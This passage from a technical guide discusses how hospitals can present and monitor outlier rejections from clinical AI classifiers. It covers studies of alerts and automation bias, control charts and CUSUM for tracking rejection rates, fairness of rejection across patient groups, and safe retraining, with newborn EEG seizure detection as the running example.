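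Staff should see a separate message when data is missing. Shashikumar and colleagues warn that a patient with few test results may get a low sepsis score, which could falsely reassure staff if the patient has no obvious signs of sepsis. They also suggest that a central team could monitor the scores as a second check while bedside staff continue to look for sepsis in the usual way. This team could also review indeterminate cases without interrupting the nurses.

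### Do outlier messages help people catch mistakes?

Shashikumar and colleagues argue that just flagging outliers is likely to help users correct a model's mistakes. Their evidence is an online experiment in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018), in which 800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple model. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. About half the participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, and their estimates were further from the model's inflated price than those of people who saw no warning.

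Without the warning, people who could see the model's formula followed its bad predictions more closely than people who couldn't, perhaps because the extra numbers distracted them from the odd layout. There was no significant difference between the two groups when the warning was shown.

This is encouraging, but a hospital's outlier detector would operate under harder conditions. The warning identified the two features that didn't fit together, whereas a distance over 22 features doesn't show which ones are responsible. The warning also appeared only when the model was badly wrong, so participants never had to deal with a false rejection.

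In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (2022), Radensky, Burson and colleagues asked eight physicians to read chest X-rays with a mock-up of an AI assistant. When an X-ray looked like a child's, the assistant showed an alert that the image was unlike its training data. All four physicians who weren't radiologists wanted this kind of alert, but only one of the four radiologists did. Some participants said the alert made them discount the AI's answer, while one radiologist complained that the AI was "making an excuse for itself". Adding examples of typical training images didn't help much. The study recorded opinions and did not measure whether the alerts improved accuracy.

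In a second study, the researchers tested alerts for very high or very low confidence on 33 radiologists and found no significant effect on accuracy. There was little room for improvement, since the radiologists' first answers were right for about seven of the eight X-rays with unusual confidence levels. The study didn't include alerts for unfamiliar inputs.

Users may like a display even if it doesn't make them more accurate. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that an AI had drawn on spinal scans. When they could see the AI's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Neither result shows that they caught more errors.

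### Hiding the answer

A system can also withhold the classifier's answer and leave the decision to a person. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with 80 wildlife photographs in which animals were hard to spot. The AI had deferred on all of them. Participants were 61.9% accurate when told only that the AI had deferred, and 58.4% accurate with no message. Showing the AI's prediction as well removed the benefit.

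However, the researchers had chosen photographs so that the AI was right about half of them, no better than chance. If a classifier is right about most of the inputs that an outlier detector rejects, hiding its answers could do more harm than good.

The best clinical evidence is less favourable. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), or any combination of the three. Each clinician first assessed three cases without AI. For the next six, one group saw all the AI's scores, and the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the scores likely to mislead. The table covers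 only the decisions where the AI's score was likely to mislead.

| | No AI | All scores shown | Misleading scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed 11 percentage points more of the needed treatments than when working alone. This matters for any system that refers outliers to a clinician, because developers often assume the clinician will then do as well as they would have alone.

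The result is worrying partly because the test conditions favored the AI. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, and about 89% of the withheld scores were wrong. A real outlier detector would probably withhold many more correct scores.

Clinicians may have taken "defers" to mean "no disease", even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't. Or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. That wouldn't happen with a seizure detector, which reports only one condition, and the absence of this effect might explain why deferral helped in the wildlife study. The share of missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before and by 13 among the others. The study was too small to test this difference properly, and the two groups also differed in age and profession, but the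 difference suggests that training could help.

### When no warning appears

Flagging some cases also affects how people treat the rest. In Patterson and Kunar (2024), *The message matters*, 152 people without medical training searched mammograms for cancer. Each saw 300 images, 30 of which showed a cancer, and the computer aid flagged 20 of those 30. Overall, participants missed more of the cancers that the aid hadn't flagged.

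Some participants saw a message only when the aid suspected a cancer, while others saw one on every image, including "Cancer Absent" when the aid suspected none. Those who saw a message on every image missed more cancers, and the gap in detection between cancers the aid flagged and those it didn't was larger. For an epoch the system couldn't read, a blank space may be safer than an explicit "no seizure", although nobody has tested this in newborn EEG. The experiments had no group without the aid, so we can't tell from them how many cancers people would have missed on their own.

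*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared showing an aid's marks automatically with letting people choose when to see them. Automatic marks reduced missed cancers from 32% to 26% but raised false alarms from 17% to 30%. Hiding outlier warnings behind a button could similarly lead to fewer false alarms but more misses.

If the outlier detector misses an outlier, staff see a normal-looking answer that may be wrong. Experience only partly protects them from being misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions for the first ten images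 were all correct, which probably increased the readers' trust. A screening step that removes the obvious failures could have a similar effect, because staff would mostly see answers to inputs the classifier handles well.

A hospital shouldn't count on staff to spot unfamiliar cases that the outlier detector misses, though they may catch some. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) found that people predicting whether defendants would reoffend were less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers when the defendants differed from those in its training data. But when people guessed someone's profession from a short biography, they agreed with the AI more often on unfamiliar cases.

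### The rejection rate as a warning signal

A change in the share of inputs that the system rejects can reveal a problem that no single rejection would. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, helps distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. If the expected rejection rate is p and the system receives n inputs a day, the usual limits are

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With an expected rejection rate of 5% and 400 inputs a day, the standard deviation of the daily rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 1.09%. Limits three standard deviations from the expected rate are about 1.7% and 8.3%, so the hospital should investigate any day with 6 or fewer rejections, or with 34 or more. If nothing has changed, a day with at least 34 rejections would occur by chance less than once a year.

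A day with very few rejections also deserves attention. The outlier detector may have stopped working, or the software may be filling in missing values with averages that make every input look familiar.

The formula assumes that inputs are independent, but EEG epochs are far from independent. One electrode that comes loose for ten minutes produces 37 bad epochs, enough to cross the limit by themselves. A newborn unit could instead count the babies who had more than, say, 10% of their epochs rejected, or base the limits on how much the daily rate varied over several normal months.

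### Sudden and slow changes

A control chart detects large, sudden changes well. If a broken data feed raises the rejection rate to 12%, the chart will probably show it on the first day. Slow changes are harder to see because each day looks much like the one before. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up small excesses over time:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k).

Here xₜ is today's rate, μ is the expected rate and k is a small allowance for normal variation. The chart raises a warning when S exceeds a limit h. Common choices are half a standard deviation for k and four standard deviations for h, which here are about 0.54 and 4.4 percentage points.

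Suppose the rate starts at 5% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a day as the hospital admits more patients of a new kind. Ignoring random variation, the ordinary chart gives a warning on day 33, when the rate reaches 8.3%. CUSUM gives one on day 15, when the rate is 6.5%.

Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), several of whom work at the FDA, compared the two charts in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*. They simulated streams of 100 images a day for 60 days and charted the images' average daily similarity to the training data rather than the rejection rate. In one test, the share of CT images taken from the wrong angle rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5% halfway through. CUSUM gave a warning two days later. The ordinary chart crossed its limit on day 34 but was back within it on most later days. In another test, other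 kinds of scan began to appear among chest X-rays, and CUSUM detected the change the same day.

CUSUM also quickly detected a small influx of children's X-rays into a stream of adult ones, but it had already given some false warnings before the change. Counting rejections would probably have worked less well. The check on individual images caught 85% of the children's X-rays but rejected 15% of the adults'. If 4% of the images came from children, the rejection rate would rise only from about 15% to 18%, well below the upper limit of about 26% for 100 images a day. A hospital with few inputs may do better to chart the average distance, which uses information from every image.

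Zamzmi and colleagues stress that a chart can show that something has changed but not what. The log can help staff find the cause. If the rejection rate jumps on one afternoon and all the extra rejections come from one monitor, the likely cause is a new device, a software update or a fault. If every patient suddenly has the same test missing, the data feed may be broken. A rise over several months on all devices is more likely to reflect a changing patient population. These are only rules of thumb, because electrodes can wear out gradually and a new ward can change the patient population suddenly.

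The expected rate should stay fixed while staff look for slow changes. If the software keeps recalculating it from recent weeks, the expected rate rises along with the actual rate, and the chart never shows a warning.

High accuracy on accepted inputs can hide a rising rejection rate. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) tested a classifier on successive quarters of COVID-19 data from Mexico. The system flagged cases whose uncertainty exceeded the 95th percentile of the training data. Performance on the other cases barely changed over time, and the flagged cases contained most of the errors. A hospital would want this result, but if the flagged share kept growing, the system would be useful for fewer and fewer patients. Hospitals should therefore track the rejection rate alongside accuracy.

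### Who gets rejected more often

A system can have an acceptable overall rejection rate and still be unfair to some groups. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) points out that the majority tends to define what counts as normal in a dataset, so outlier detectors may flag minorities more often. A nearest-neighbour check can do this just because a minority has fewer examples. If a group covers as large an area of a two-feature space as the majority but has a tenth as many examples, a patient's k-th nearest neighbour within that group is about √10, or 3.2, times as far away. If the two groups don't overlap, a single distance limit will reject patients from the smaller group much more often.

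If the outlier detector rejects inputs from a minority group more often, defaulting to a negative result misses more disease in that group. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of cases in both groups, but the outlier detector rejects 5% of the correct detections in the majority and 20% in the minority. Sensitivity falls to 76% in the majority and 64% in the minority. If the minority makes up a tenth of the cases, overall sensitivity is 74.8%, and staff can't see the gap from that figure alone.

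To measure this, a developer needs three figures for each group: the share of all inputs rejected, the share of true cases rejected, and the sensitivity of the whole system. The share of true cases rejected is the most important but the hardest to estimate. If the system rejects 8 of 40 true cases in a small group, the estimate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 36%.

Published studies rarely report these figures for outlier detectors. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* comes closest, with a separate AUROC for each range of skin types. It was 0.83 for the lightest, 0.84 and 0.85 for the intermediate types, and 0.94 for the darkest. The last figure comes from only 28 familiar images and 18 outliers. Even a reliable AUROC wouldn't measure how often a shared limit rejects a group's familiar images, because it only compares images within that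 group. If every image of dark skin had a higher outlier score, the AUROC for that group could still be excellent while a shared limit rejected most of its familiar images.

Systems that reject inputs because of low confidence have been studied more. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) tested such systems on five collections of images and text. Rejecting more inputs often improved accuracy for the groups that already had the most accurate predictions and sometimes reduced it for the others. Training the classifier to be about equally accurate for all groups largely solved the problem. Only one of the five collections, a set of chest X-rays, was medical. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) notes that only a few studies have examined how rejection affects fairness.

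One possible remedy is to require equal rejection rates across groups. *FairOD* (2020) describes a detector designed to produce similar rates without using group membership when it makes a decision. It is also designed to rank the truly high-risk cases first within each group, so that it can't equalise the rates by flagging people at random. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) describes a method that lets the developer choose the rejection rate based on how many experts are available, while meeting a fairness requirement on the accepted cases.

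Equal rejection rates are not always the right goal in medicine. Premature babies may have more electrode trouble than full-term ones, and accepting their corrupted signals to equalise the rates wouldn't help them. Loosening the limit for a group with little training data exposes its patients to a classifier that nobody has tested well on people like them. Collecting more data from that group addresses both the high rejection rate and the lack of testing. Until then, a referral to a clinician is safer for these patients than an automatic "no disease".

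### When to retrain

Shashikumar and colleagues suggest using weekly or monthly rates of indeterminate results to trigger a planned change, such as fine-tuning the model on the hospital's own patients. They cite a discussion paper in which the FDA asked for comments on regulating changes to medical software that learns from data. That paper was a proposal, so a developer needs to check the current rules before updating a device.

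Retraining makes sense when experts find that many rejected inputs are good recordings of patients the system is meant to serve, as with the recovering babies whose data seemed to improve the Helsinki detector. A high rejection rate alone isn't a reason to retrain. For example, if a new monitor records amplitude in the wrong units, the hospital should fix the units instead.

A developer could proceed like this:

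1. Take a random sample of rejected inputs, with extra cases from small patient groups.
2. Have experts label each one as a fault, a familiar condition or a new one, and mark whether the disease is present.
3. Repair the causes of the faults.
4. Add the good recordings to the classifier's training data and retrain it.
5. Test the new classifier on other patients of the same kind.
6. If it does well, add the good recordings to the outlier detector's reference set too.
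7. Recalculate the feature scaling, the distances, every rejection limit and the expected rejection rate.
8. Check that the new system still rejects a stored collection of known faults.

Experts must provide the labels in step 2. If the log records every rejected epoch as "no seizure" and the developer uses those entries as training labels, the classifier will learn to label unusual seizures as "no seizure". The outlier detector will then accept similar seizures as familiar, and the classifier will miss them with high confidence.

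Adding faults to the reference set can be just as harmful. They make similar faults look familiar, and they can also distort the scaling. Suppose amplitude in the training data has a mean of 30 microvolts and a standard deviation of 20. An epoch at 200 microvolts is 8.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the developer then adds artefacts at 500 microvolts until they make up 2% of the data, the mean rises to about 39 and the standard deviation to about 69. The same epoch is now only 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so it looks much less unusual, even though the added artefacts have a far higher amplitude.

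Correctly labelled artefacts can help train the classifier by teaching it not to mistake movement for a seizure. The developer can therefore keep two datasets, one with labelled artefacts for the classifier and one without them for the outlier detector.
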